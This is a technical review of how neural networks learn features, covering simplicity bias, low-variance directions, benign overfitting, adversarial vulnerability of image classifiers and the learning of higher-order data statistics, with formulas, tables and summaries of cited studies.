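In images, a feature's amplitude partly depends on how many pixels it covers. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable clue. Backgrounds can become shortcuts partly because they fill so much of the picture. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Making the bird larger or removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on birds whose surroundings didn't match their type.

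### From simple to complex features as data grow

Marty and colleagues predict when a network will switch from a simple feature to a better one. In their account, a network behaves as if it were compressing the training labels. Each rule has a fixed cost of $L$ bits to describe it, plus an average of $h$ bits per example to correct its errors and uncertainty. The total for $N$ examples is $L + Nh$. A simple rule has a low fixed cost, and a more predictive rule has a low cost per example, so the complex rule becomes cheaper when

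$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}} - h_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, if the complex rule takes 900 more bits to describe and saves 0.3 bits per example, the switch comes at 3,000 examples.

This may explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the perfectly reliable slabs. The noisy linear coordinate leaves a tenth of the labels undetermined, so encoding the labels with it takes only about 0.1 bits per example. The slab rule saves those 0.1 bits, so offsetting each extra bit in its description takes ten more examples. When the slabs are the only feature, each label takes about one bit to encode until the network learns them, so switching from the linear coordinate to the slabs should take roughly ten times as many examples as learning the slabs alone. Gradient starvation suggests a similar factor, because only the ambiguous tenth of the examples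 still has a large loss after the network has learned the linear coordinate.

Marty and colleagues tested their prediction by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The digits' colour was a simple but unreliable clue. In other versions, a small watermark was a very reliable clue, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use it. With more data, networks moved from colour to shape, and from shape to watermarks. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

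The theory predicts an abrupt switch between features because it compares only rules that use one feature at a time, but the networks switched gradually. Making the prediction also requires a separate training run for each feature to measure its description length. The results show that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when both are present, but someone has to identify the features first.

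On this account, more data does not always make a network more robust. Colour and watermarks are both spurious features, since their link with the label can change in new data. The network relies on colour when it has too few training examples and can learn the watermarks when it has too many. With a number in between, simplicity bias helps by keeping the network reliant on the digit's shape.

### When the bias helps

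Chang and colleagues tested how much simplicity bias suits different image tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP models, which had learned to match photographs with captions, on CIFAR-10. In the ResNet versions, they made the activation function smoother by lowering a setting β from 1, its value for an ordinary ReLU. They measured simplicity bias as the model's sensitivity to low image frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones. This ratio measures a preference for coarse over fine detail, which is different from whether the network computes a low-frequency function.

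The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The second accuracy column is for images that an attacker altered slightly, using the network's gradients to find the most damaging change.

| β | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 and two shifted test sets | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.0% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8% | 28.1% |
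| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.1% | 26.6% |

A stronger bias towards coarse detail slightly improved accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, but greatly reduced accuracy under adversarial attack. This drop is consistent with Shah and colleagues' argument that networks are easier to fool when they rely on a few simple features.

The best setting also depended on the images and the architecture. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the ResNets did best with only slight smoothing, at β = 0.9. Chang and colleagues suggest that classifying these larger, more intricate images requires more fine detail than classifying CIFAR-10's. A vision transformer, which already had a stronger bias, did best on iWildCam when they weakened that bias.

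Most of the gains in ordinary accuracy are only 1 or 2 percentage points, and Chang and colleagues chose the best settings by looking at the test results, which tends to exaggerate them. The shifted CIFAR-10 test sets are new collections of similar photographs and contain no deliberately misleading feature. A preference for coarse detail could be harmful if the spurious feature is coarse, as the background is in Waterbirds.

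## What do errors along low-variance directions cost?

A model can end up with the wrong weight along a low-variance direction for three reasons. Training may stop too early, since the error there shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is slow when the variance $\lambda$ is small. Noise in the labels may make the weight inaccurate even if training runs to the end. And if the inputs never vary along the direction, the data contain no information about the weight.

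Training to the end gives the ordinary least-squares fit, if there are at least as many examples as dimensions. For $n$ examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise term in the early-stopping formula of Ali and colleagues then reduces to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda}$$

This is the weight's sampling variance, which measures how much the fitted weight varies from one training set to another. It grows as λ shrinks, because the weight has a smaller effect on each label while the noise stays the same.

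These problems need different remedies. Longer training or a second-order optimiser brings the weight closer to its least-squares value, but that value may be mostly noise. More examples reduce the noise. Neither remedy helps if λ is zero, because the gradient along the direction is then also zero and the weight stays at its initial value.

### Why ordinary test error hides the damage

Weight errors add $\sum_i \lambda_i e_i^2$ to the expected squared error on new inputs from the same source, where $e_i$ is the weight error along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs along that direction. As in the training loss, a weight error of a given size therefore adds less along a low-variance direction.

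Suppose the true weight along a direction is 1, the model has learned 0.5, and the variance there is 0.01. The mistake adds 0.0025 to the test error. If the variance rises to 1 when the model is used, the same mistake adds 0.25, 100 times as much. This could happen to a model trained on photographs from one evenly lit room and then used outdoors, where brightness varies far more.

Under ordinary least squares, the test error gives no hint of which weights are uncertain. Multiplying the weight's sampling variance by λ gives $\sigma^2/n$, so noise adds the same amount to the test error along every direction. If the variance in use is $\tilde\lambda$ instead of λ, the amount becomes

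$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\lambda}{\lambda}$$

A change like this, where the input distribution changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, is called a covariate shift. It can also reduce the error if the new inputs vary less along the badly learned directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) derives the average error of kernel regression when the training and test distributions differ, and finds that a mismatch sometimes helps in this setting too. The test distribution doesn't affect the fitted function, only how much each of its errors contributes to the average.

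### Benign overfitting

Models with more dimensions than examples can sometimes fit every noisy label exactly and still predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) explains when this happens for minimum-norm interpolation, which picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent from zero does. Overfitting is harmless, or benign, if the data have a few high-variance directions that carry the signal and very many low-variance directions that can absorb the noise.

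Suppose the labels of 100 training examples depend on one input direction with variance 1, plus noise. The inputs also vary along 10,000 minor directions, with variance 0.0001 in each. An example's coordinates along these directions form its minor vector, which has length about 1. The minor vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.01. The model can therefore fit the noise in each label by adding a multiple of that example's minor vector to the weights. A new input's minor vector is almost perpendicular to all 100 of these, so each training example adds about a hundredth of its noise to the prediction, with a random sign. Together they add only about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error.

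For $k$ high-variance directions, the total cost of noise is roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right)$$

where $R$ is the effective dimension of the minor directions, here 10,000. The first term is the usual cost of estimating $k$ weights, and the second is the cost of the absorbed noise. The variances of the minor directions must also add up to much less than $n$, because their total acts like a ridge penalty on the useful weights. In the example the total is 1, which shrinks the useful weight by about 1%.

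The weights still contain the absorbed noise, however, so a covariate shift can increase the error. Suppose the variance along every minor direction rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The minor vector of a new input becomes ten times as long, so the absorbed noise adds 100 times as much to the squared error, about the full noise variance. If only one of the 10,000 variances rises, even to 1, the error from noise grows by only another 1% of the noise variance. But the model has learned only about 1% of any true signal along that direction. If the true weight there is 1, the missing signal adds about 0.0001 to the squared error before the shift and about 1 after it.

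*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for shifts that change the variances but keep the principal components. If the high variances change by a factor α and the low ones by a factor β, the error from noise becomes roughly $\sigma^2(\alpha k/n + \beta n/R)$. The larger $R$ is relative to $n$, the more the low variances can rise before this error becomes large. Adding low-variance directions doesn't reduce the effect of a rise in the high variances.

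When the two factors have opposite effects, the outcome depends on $R$. In a simulation with 60 examples and 10 high-variance directions, Mallinar and colleagues doubled the high variances and cut the low ones to a tenth. This reduced the error when the number of input dimensions was only somewhat larger than the number of examples, and increased it when the number was much larger. Taken literally, the formula implies that the effect switches from reducing the error to increasing it at about 320 low-variance directions.

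Linear models on CIFAR-10 showed similar effects. Blurring the test images, which lowers their variance, improved accuracy, while adding pixel noise, which raises the low variances, reduced it. Blurring did not help a ResNet trained on the same images. Mallinar and colleagues found that networks followed the linear theory when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, regardless of the networks' width. When the inputs had fewer dimensions than there were examples, as is usual for image classifiers, both kinds of shift increased the error, though the kind that hurts linear models still increased it more. The number of parameters therefore does not reliably indicate whether benign overfitting applies.

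Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, allowed any test covariance. They found that the minor directions need a high effective dimension in the training data, but that only their overall variance matters in the test data. They also constructed a case with a large shift along the minor directions, where the error of ridge regression falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the penalty, while the error of principal component regression falls as $1/n$. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.01 and 0.0001.

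Principal component regression succeeds because it drops the low-variance directions. It is guaranteed to work only if the signal lies entirely along the high-variance directions and the gap between the high and low variances is large enough to distinguish the two groups. If the labels depend on a low-variance direction, dropping it permanently loses that part of the signal.

Errors along low-variance directions cause problems because the covariance differs between training and use, not because it is unusual. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) proves that adding any amount of variance along $k$ directions, in both the training and test data, changes the test error due to noise by at most $3k/n$ times the noise variance.

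### Small changes to a single input

An adversarial perturbation has a similar effect to a covariate shift, but on one input at a time. If a linear model has a weight of 5 where the correct weight is 0, along a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.01, the mistake changes a typical output by 0.05. An attacker who moves an input by 0.3 along that direction changes the output by 1.5, however little the training data varied there.

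According to *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in 2017 that adversarial images vary more than clean ones along the later principal components, which are the low-variance directions. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how to train a hidden trigger into an image classifier, using faint patterns confined to the last principal components of the training images. A classifier can therefore have a weakness that lies entirely in low-variance directions, but the experimenters planted this one deliberately, so it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces adversarial examples.

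### Directions that the data never use

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies the extreme case where the variance along some directions is zero. The inputs have $d$ coordinates but all lie in a linear subspace, with $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it. The network has one hidden layer, and training adjusts only that layer's weights.

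The gradient for each neuron's weights is a linear combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace that contains the data. The part of the weights perpendicular to this subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. This part has no effect on inputs from the data, but it changes the output for inputs outside the subspace.

Melamed and colleagues proved that, at any point in the subspace, the slope of the output along the unused directions is very likely to be at least

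$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, this is 0.47. An input with 784 coordinates of size about 1 has length 28. If the network's output there is 3 and the slope stays the same, a step of about 6 is enough to change the answer. The outputs on the hardest training examples also stay fairly small, because the logistic loss gives almost no gradient once an example has a comfortable margin.

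A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the answer changes, so they also proved that some perturbation changes it. This perturbation combines the leftover weights of all the neurons, and the same direction works for every input in the subspace. The proof needs far more unused directions than neurons (about 4,000 for ten neurons and 10,000 input coordinates), so it doesn't apply to wide networks.

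If leftover initial weights are the cause, making them smaller should help. Weight decay shrinks them a little at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.001, less than 1% of their original size remains after 50,000 steps. Another way is to start with smaller weights, which Melamed and colleagues tested on a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. Fooling the network then took larger perturbations outside the data's subspace, but the size needed within it hardly changed, as expected if leftover weights are the cause.

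Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this weakness would disappear if training ran to convergence. The learned weights keep growing under the logistic loss, while the leftover weights stay fixed and become negligible by comparison. They propose instead that each cluster of examples has a small random offset outside the main directions of the data, and that the network learns to use these offsets. In their simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly.

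Their theory predicts that networks become easier to fool as the input gains dimensions without gaining information. Adding a plain grey border to the digits made a convolutional network trained on MNIST easier to fool. Raising the resolution from 64 to 320 pixels a side had the same effect on a ResNet-18 that distinguished dogs from churches. The resolution test is weaker evidence because it limited the change to each pixel, so more pixels allowed a larger total change. In the border test, smaller perturbations were enough to fool the network even when measured by their total length.

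### Directions that the data barely use

Real images vary along many directions that contribute little to the total variance. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 principal components of CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. Earlier studies found that discarding low-variance components did not make networks robust, although it should have removed much of their adversarial vulnerability if unused directions were the cause. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is because the network needs some of the low-variance directions and learns them too slowly.

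The paper's example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and distinguishes most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak, the low-variance feature, distinguishes the rest. Gradient descent learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly. Partway through training, the boundary may classify every example correctly but pass so close to some of them that a small change in the beak feature changes the predicted class.

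Haldar and colleagues proved two theorems about this, for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. In their data, the classes overlap along the high-variance directions but not along the low-variance ones. Let $s$ and $r$ be the standard deviations within a class along the high- and low-variance directions. According to the first theorem, the high-variance weights get within a distance $\delta$ of their best values in on the order of $\log(1/\delta)$ steps. The low-variance weights take $(s/r)^2$ times as many steps, which is the ratio of the variances, as in linear regression.

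The second theorem shows that the high-variance weights alone can bring the loss down to a threshold of roughly $\nu \ln 2$, where $\nu$ measures how much the classes overlap along the high-variance directions. Training reaches this threshold quickly, but any further progress is slower by the same factor of $(s/r)^2$. With 5% overlap, the threshold is about 0.035, which is low enough for training to look finished. If the classes do not overlap along these directions, the high-variance features are enough to separate them and the delay does not matter.

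The theorems define low variance by the spread within each class, but learning speed also depends on the distance between the classes, because the gradient depends on the feature's average square. If the beak feature is 1 for every bird and −1 for every insect, it has no spread within either class, but logistic regression learns it quickly unless wing length has a much larger scale. The explanation therefore works only if the gap between the classes is also small compared with the variation in the other features.

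If slow learning causes the weakness, longer training should reduce it. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, for up to 1,000 passes through the data. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels, within a fixed limit, to increase the loss. The training loss was near zero after about 10 passes and test accuracy stayed level, but accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose faster when they added KFAC, an approximate second-order method that takes larger steps where the loss is flatter.

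| Dataset and training | Largest change per pixel (pixels run from 0 to 1) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with KFAC | 0.3 | About 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with KFAC | 0.3 | About 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes without KFAC | 8/255 | About 60% |

For comparison, Haldar and colleagues cite 3.5% accuracy for ordinary training on MNIST under an attack of the same strength. On CIFAR-10, they cite 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images. Their account also suggests that adversarial training works because the perturbations add variance along every direction, including those where the original data had little, so the network learns the corresponding weights faster.

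These gains may be smaller than they look. Very long training makes networks very confident, which makes the gradient of the loss extremely small. The attack follows this gradient, which can even round to zero when computed. The attack then fails even though a damaging perturbation exists. Haldar and colleagues used no other kind of attack. They also did not measure whether the networks' weights had improved along low-variance directions in particular, so the results fit their explanation but do not confirm its mechanism.

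Longer training did not make networks more robust when they used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. Haldar and colleagues suggest that these networks approach a different final solution. Ordinary networks tend towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, while networks with batch normalisation tend to give all examples similar margins, which leaves some of them close to the boundary. Slow learning therefore cannot be the main cause of adversarial examples in the many modern classifiers that use batch normalisation.

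### Which principal components do perturbations use?

If low variance were the whole explanation, perturbations should be largest along the lowest-variance components. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, tested this on twelve convolutional networks trained on small photographs, three for each of four tasks. For 10,000 images per network, Mouton searched for the nearest point where the predicted class changed, then split the perturbation into its principal components.

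| Components | Share of the data's variance | Share of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | Under about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | Most of the rest, and the largest share per component |
| Lowest | 1% | Usually 40% to 80%, spread over very many components |

Perturbations thus lie mostly outside the high-variance directions, as all the accounts above predict. But a typical middle-variance component contributes more than a typical lowest-variance one. The lowest-variance group has a large share mainly because it has so many components, and Mouton's calculation increases that share further because it adds up the components' absolute sizes rather than their squares. If one component has size 1 and a hundred others have size 0.05 each, the hundred make up 83% of the summed sizes but only 20% of the squared length.

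The peak in the middle is hard to explain by leftover initial weights alone, because they would make a fully connected network about equally sensitive along all unused directions. Convolutional networks have built-in directional biases that may reduce their sensitivity along the lowest components, but Mouton's measurements cannot separate this effect from that of the data.

The network may instead have learned patterns along the middle components that do help to predict the class. Mouton recounts an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network only on adversarial images, labelled with the wrong classes that the perturbations had produced. The network still classified ordinary test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are useful for prediction, even though people don't notice them. A perturbation can then work by exploiting a correct weight, and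 better learning along low-variance directions would not stop it from working.

Mouton's measurement appears to have had no direct follow-up. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers a related question for models that process both images and text, but it concerns the directions that the models' internal layers amplify least, which are not necessarily low-variance directions in the data.

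## When does the covariance fail to predict what a network learns?

The covariance Σ measures only how pairs of input coordinates vary together, so two classes can have the same mean and covariance and still differ. Suppose the inputs in one class are standard Gaussian in every direction. The other class is the same except along one direction $v$, where the coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1 along $v$. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 3 for the Gaussian class and 1 for the other. Every linear or quadratic function of the inputs has the same average in both classes, so none is correlated with the label. The covariance is the identity matrix for every choice of $v$, so it can't be used to identify $v$.

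Such differences lie in the higher-order statistics, which are averages of products of three or more inputs, beyond what the mean and covariance already imply. The Hermite formula does not cover them because it assumes nearly Gaussian data. (ResNet-18's trouble with some orientations and the flat errors in the Poisson problem have other causes.)

### Means and covariances first

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks classify using the data's means and covariances early in training and use higher-order statistics only later. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

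They worked out the stages for a single neuron that separates two rectangles in the plane. Its weights first point along the difference between the two class means. They then turn towards the linear discriminant, which corrects that direction for the covariance within each class. Finally, fourth-order statistics turn them towards the direction that separates the rectangles perfectly. The neuron's boundary is a straight line throughout, so the statistics that determine its direction become more complex but the function does not.

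Refinetti and colleagues trained a deep network, ResNet-18, on imitations of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the real photographs. The crudest imitation drew each class from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on this imitation was as accurate on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on two better imitations, made with generative networks, were as accurate for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Vision transformers and ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet fell behind in the same order when trained on the three imitations.

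These experiments use the covariance within each class, which depends on the labels. Σ pools the classes and contains less information. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether networks learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. Refinetti and colleagues could not build an imitation of the data that stops at the third or fourth order, because no distribution has chosen statistics up to either order and none above it.

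Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They shifted and stretched the images of one CIFAR-10 class until their mean and covariance matched those of another class. After about 1,000 steps, a ConvNeXt network classified over 40% of these images as the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% by chance. They also generated images that had a class's mean and covariance but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on these images rose early in training and then fell, often below chance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it hardly fell, probably because samples with the right mean and covariance already look like real digits and clothes.

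On CIFAR-10, covariance predicts the order of learning at the start of training but not the final accuracy, because the trained network relies on statistics that a Gaussian approximation of the data lacks.

In text, the counterparts to these statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on, which Belrose and colleagues proved are equivalent to the moments of the vectors that encode the tokens. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on sequences generated from these frequencies alone. The loss on single-token sequences reached its low point before the loss on pair sequences, both within the first few hundred steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. By then the models had begun to infer the statistics of a sequence from the sequence itself, which image classifiers cannot do.

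Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) extended the finding to image generators in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. They trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the real images. They also proved, for a simple denoiser with $d$ inputs, that learning a high-variance direction takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, while learning a direction that stands out only in its fourth-order statistics takes at least on the order of $d^3$. If the positions along the two directions are correlated, the number of examples needed for the second direction also becomes proportional to $d$, because learning the first direction then helps the denoiser find the second.

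The order in which networks learn statistics is better established than its cause. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks simply favour patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, and that natural data happen to contain many patterns that low-order statistics describe. Controlled changes to the training data would test this, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

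### Amplitudes and phases

Networks learn higher-order statistics from photographs, though they should hardly be able to if this takes $d^3$ examples. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) explains why they can. An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In textures, where any pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere, the principal components are these waves, and the variance along each is its average squared amplitude. The phases affect only the higher-order statistics. They also determine most of what people see. For example, an image with the phases of a bird photograph and the amplitudes of a snake photograph looks like a noisy bird.

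Ricci and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to distinguish photographs of cotton and lace, cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches. They tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first the network did about as well on the swapped patches as on normal ones, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches because it had started to use the phases.

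Ricci and colleagues built an artificial task with $N$ inputs to measure how many steps it takes to learn from phases alone. One class is Gaussian. In the other, the phase of a single wave is altered, which leaves the mean and covariance unchanged and shows up only in fourth-order statistics. The learner is a single neuron that sees a new example at every step. For isotropic inputs, they proved that the neuron learns nothing about the altered wave in far fewer than $N^3$ steps, and that $N^3$ steps times a logarithmic factor are enough. $N^3$ is about 17 million for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and about a billion for one of 32 by 32.

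The cubic cost comes from a slow start. Let α be the overlap between the neuron's weights and the altered wave, and let λ be the variance along that wave. Because the signal is of fourth order, the loss depends on $\lambda^2\alpha^4$, and the overlap grows roughly as

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto \lambda^2\alpha^3$$

Random weights of length 1 start with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt N$. With $\lambda = 1$, the overlap grows at a relative rate of $\lambda^2\alpha^2 = 1/N$, so it needs a time of order $N$ to become large. The steps must be as small as $1/N^2$, or the noise in single examples exceeds the signal. Covering a time of order $N$ therefore takes about $N^3$ steps.

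If λ is about $\sqrt N$ instead, the relative growth rate starts at about 1. A step size of order $1/N$ is then small enough, and the number of steps is nearly proportional to $N$. Variances this large are realistic, since the amplitudes in photographs follow a power law in which a few coarse waves have most of the variance.

This near-linear scaling is a conjecture supported by a derivation, whereas the cubic scaling is a theorem. Ricci and colleagues did not calculate how random fluctuations between examples affect the result, and they replaced the power law with a handful of large variances. The speed-up also requires the altered wave to be one of the high-variance waves. If its variance stays near 1, the formula gives no comparable speed-up, even when the other large variances are of order $N$.

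Their experiments on real images support the conjecture. They trained networks on three versions of the cotton and lace patches:

- the original patches;
- patches with every amplitude set to 1, so that all waves had equal variance;
- patches in which the lace images had received the amplitudes of cotton images.

In the last two versions, only the phases distinguish the classes. Learning began much later with flat amplitudes than with the shared cotton amplitudes. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on ImageNet images grouped into ten classes and on CIFAR-100.

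So the covariance speeds up learning here even though it carries no information about the class. In a simulation with 300 inputs and six high-variance waves, the neuron's weight vector turned towards all six within about 100,000 steps. It then turned away from the five useless waves and stayed aligned with the altered one. The loss began to fall only after about a million steps.

In this case, the predicted sample size was wrong, but the network learned amplitudes before phases, as expected. Assuming isotropic inputs gives a far too pessimistic estimate for photographs, and so does assuming that the covariance matters only if it differs between the classes. The $N^3$ estimate is also specific to the training method. For the related problem of finding one relevant direction, *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) describes a method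 that needs about $N^2$ samples for a fourth-order signal.

### When a network beats a fixed kernel

A kernel cannot turn towards useful directions during training, so it depends on the covariance to make them prominent from the start. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, analysed this with a spiked covariance. Of $d$ input directions, the target depends on only $d_0$. The variance is $r^2$ along these useful directions and 1 along the rest. For rotation-invariant kernels, the number of examples depends on an effective dimension, which they define differently from Karkada and colleagues:

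$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(d_0,\ \frac{d}{r^2}\right)$$

Learning the degree-$\ell$ polynomial part of the target takes slightly more than $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ examples. The table gives these counts for 1,000 inputs, 10 of them useful, without constants or logarithms.

| Variance along the useful directions | Effective dimension | Examples for a quadratic target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
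| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

A network that can find the 10 useful directions does not need them to have high variance. Its advantage over a kernel is therefore largest on isotropic data and shrinks as the useful directions gain variance. This may explain why kernels nearly match fully connected networks on some image datasets, although theorists can construct targets on which kernels fail badly.

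Ghorbani and colleagues added high-frequency noise to both the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST. The noise makes the data more isotropic but barely changes the coarse shapes that identify the clothes. Without noise, a two-layer network and several kernel methods had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernel methods' accuracy fell quickly, while the network's fell much less. A prediction from the covariance and a fixed kernel therefore underestimates the network's final accuracy on the noisier images.

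The size of the advantage also depends on the target. A single-direction target has the form $g(u \cdot x)$, where $u$ is an unknown direction and $g$ is an unknown polynomial. Its information exponent $s$ is the lowest nonzero degree in the Hermite expansion of $g$. On isotropic data, a kernel needs about $d^p$ examples, where $p$ is the degree of $g$. A network needs about $d^s$, or $d^{s/2}$ with some methods, according to *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025).

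Suppose $g$ has a linear part and a part of degree 4, and the input has 100 dimensions. A kernel needs on the order of 100 million examples to learn the degree-4 part. A network can find $u$ from the linear part with on the order of a hundred examples, and then only has to learn a function of a single number. If $g$ has only the degree-4 part, then $s = p = 4$ and there is no linear part from which to find $u$. If the network then needs on the order of $d^s$ examples, it has no advantage over the kernel.

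### One direction and one spike

On anisotropic data, the covariance can give training the initial signal it needs to find the target direction $u$. In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues gave the inputs a variance of $1 + \kappa$ along one direction, the spike, and 1 in every other direction. The number of examples needed to learn a single-direction target then depends on the size of the spike and on the cosine of the angle between the spike and $u$. The table shows how many examples their theory requires when $s = 4$, ignoring constants and small corrections to the exponents. The theory assumes that training multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the covariance, which is called preconditioning.

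| Spike size κ | Perfect alignment, 1 | Alignment $d^{-1/4}$ | Alignment $d^{-1/2}$, typical of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d^4$ | $d^4$ | $d^4$ |
| $d^{1/2}$ | $d^{2.5}$ | $d^{2.5}$ | $d^4$ |
| $d^{3/4}$ | $d^{1.75}$ | $d^{1.75}$ | $d^{2.5}$ |
| $d$ | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |

A spike that is poorly aligned with the target has to be larger before it helps. A spike of size $d$ helps even if the target's direction is random, because half the variance of $u \cdot x$ then comes from the spike. Without preconditioning, the smallest number of examples needed is about $d^3$, which improves on isotropic data only if $s$ is above 3. Two datasets with the same Σ can therefore need very different numbers of examples, depending on the target's direction, so Σ alone does not predict the sample size.

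Learning can also fail completely when the neuron's weights are kept at length 1 during training, as they are in many theoretical studies. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that gradient flow with this constraint cannot recover the target's direction for moderately large spikes, even with unlimited data and a spike exactly along the target, where the highest-variance direction is the only useful one. Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, solves the problem. This suggests that learning fails because the neuron's inputs grow much larger as it turns towards the spike, and weights of fixed length cannot scale them down. Ricci and colleagues found that large variances help a neuron with fixed-length weights, but they used a different loss and a different task, so the results do not conflict.

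A low loss is weak evidence that the weights are right, as in linear regression. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (2025) makes the same point for the target $(u \cdot x)^2$ on inputs whose variances follow a power law.

### Where the gradient points

Principal-component bias suggests that a network's weights should move along the top component first. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, show when this is true of the first layer in a two-layer network. Their data have a spike, a direction with extra variance, on top of variances that may fall off as a power law. The first layer's gradient is close to a matrix of rank two, so every neuron's update is approximately a combination of the same two directions. One direction is the spike, and the other is the average of the inputs without their spike component, weighted by the network's current errors.

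For smooth activations and $n$ examples, the size of the spike decides which direction dominates:

- If the spike's variance is below about $\sqrt n$, the gradient has one main direction. It follows the errors, unless the errors are themselves strongly correlated with position along the spike.
- Between about $\sqrt n$ and $n$, both directions matter.
- Above about $n$, the gradient points along the spike, whether or not the spike helps with the task.

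In Sonthalia and colleagues' simulations, which used 750 examples, the thresholds are variances of roughly 27 and 750. ReLU strengthens the part of the gradient along the spike relative to the part that follows the errors. On MNIST, where the top component is above the upper threshold, the gradient pointed along that component, as predicted. On CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained ResNet-18, the top component was between the thresholds, and the part that follows the errors dominated.

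Below the lower threshold, the covariance can fail to predict which direction the weights move along first. It need not be the top component, even though that component has the most variance. In one simulation with a medium spike, the gradient followed the errors first and switched to the spike during training, but the switch was not visible in the loss, which fell smoothly. The theorems describe single gradient steps and do not cover how many examples a network needs or how accurate it becomes.

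### Parity functions

In a parity task, the input is $d$ random bits, and the label is whether $k$ of them have an odd sum. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the covariance is the same whichever $k$ bits determine the label, so it can't be used to identify them. The label is also uncorrelated with any combination of fewer than $k$ bits. When $k = 8$, for example, knowing seven of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label.

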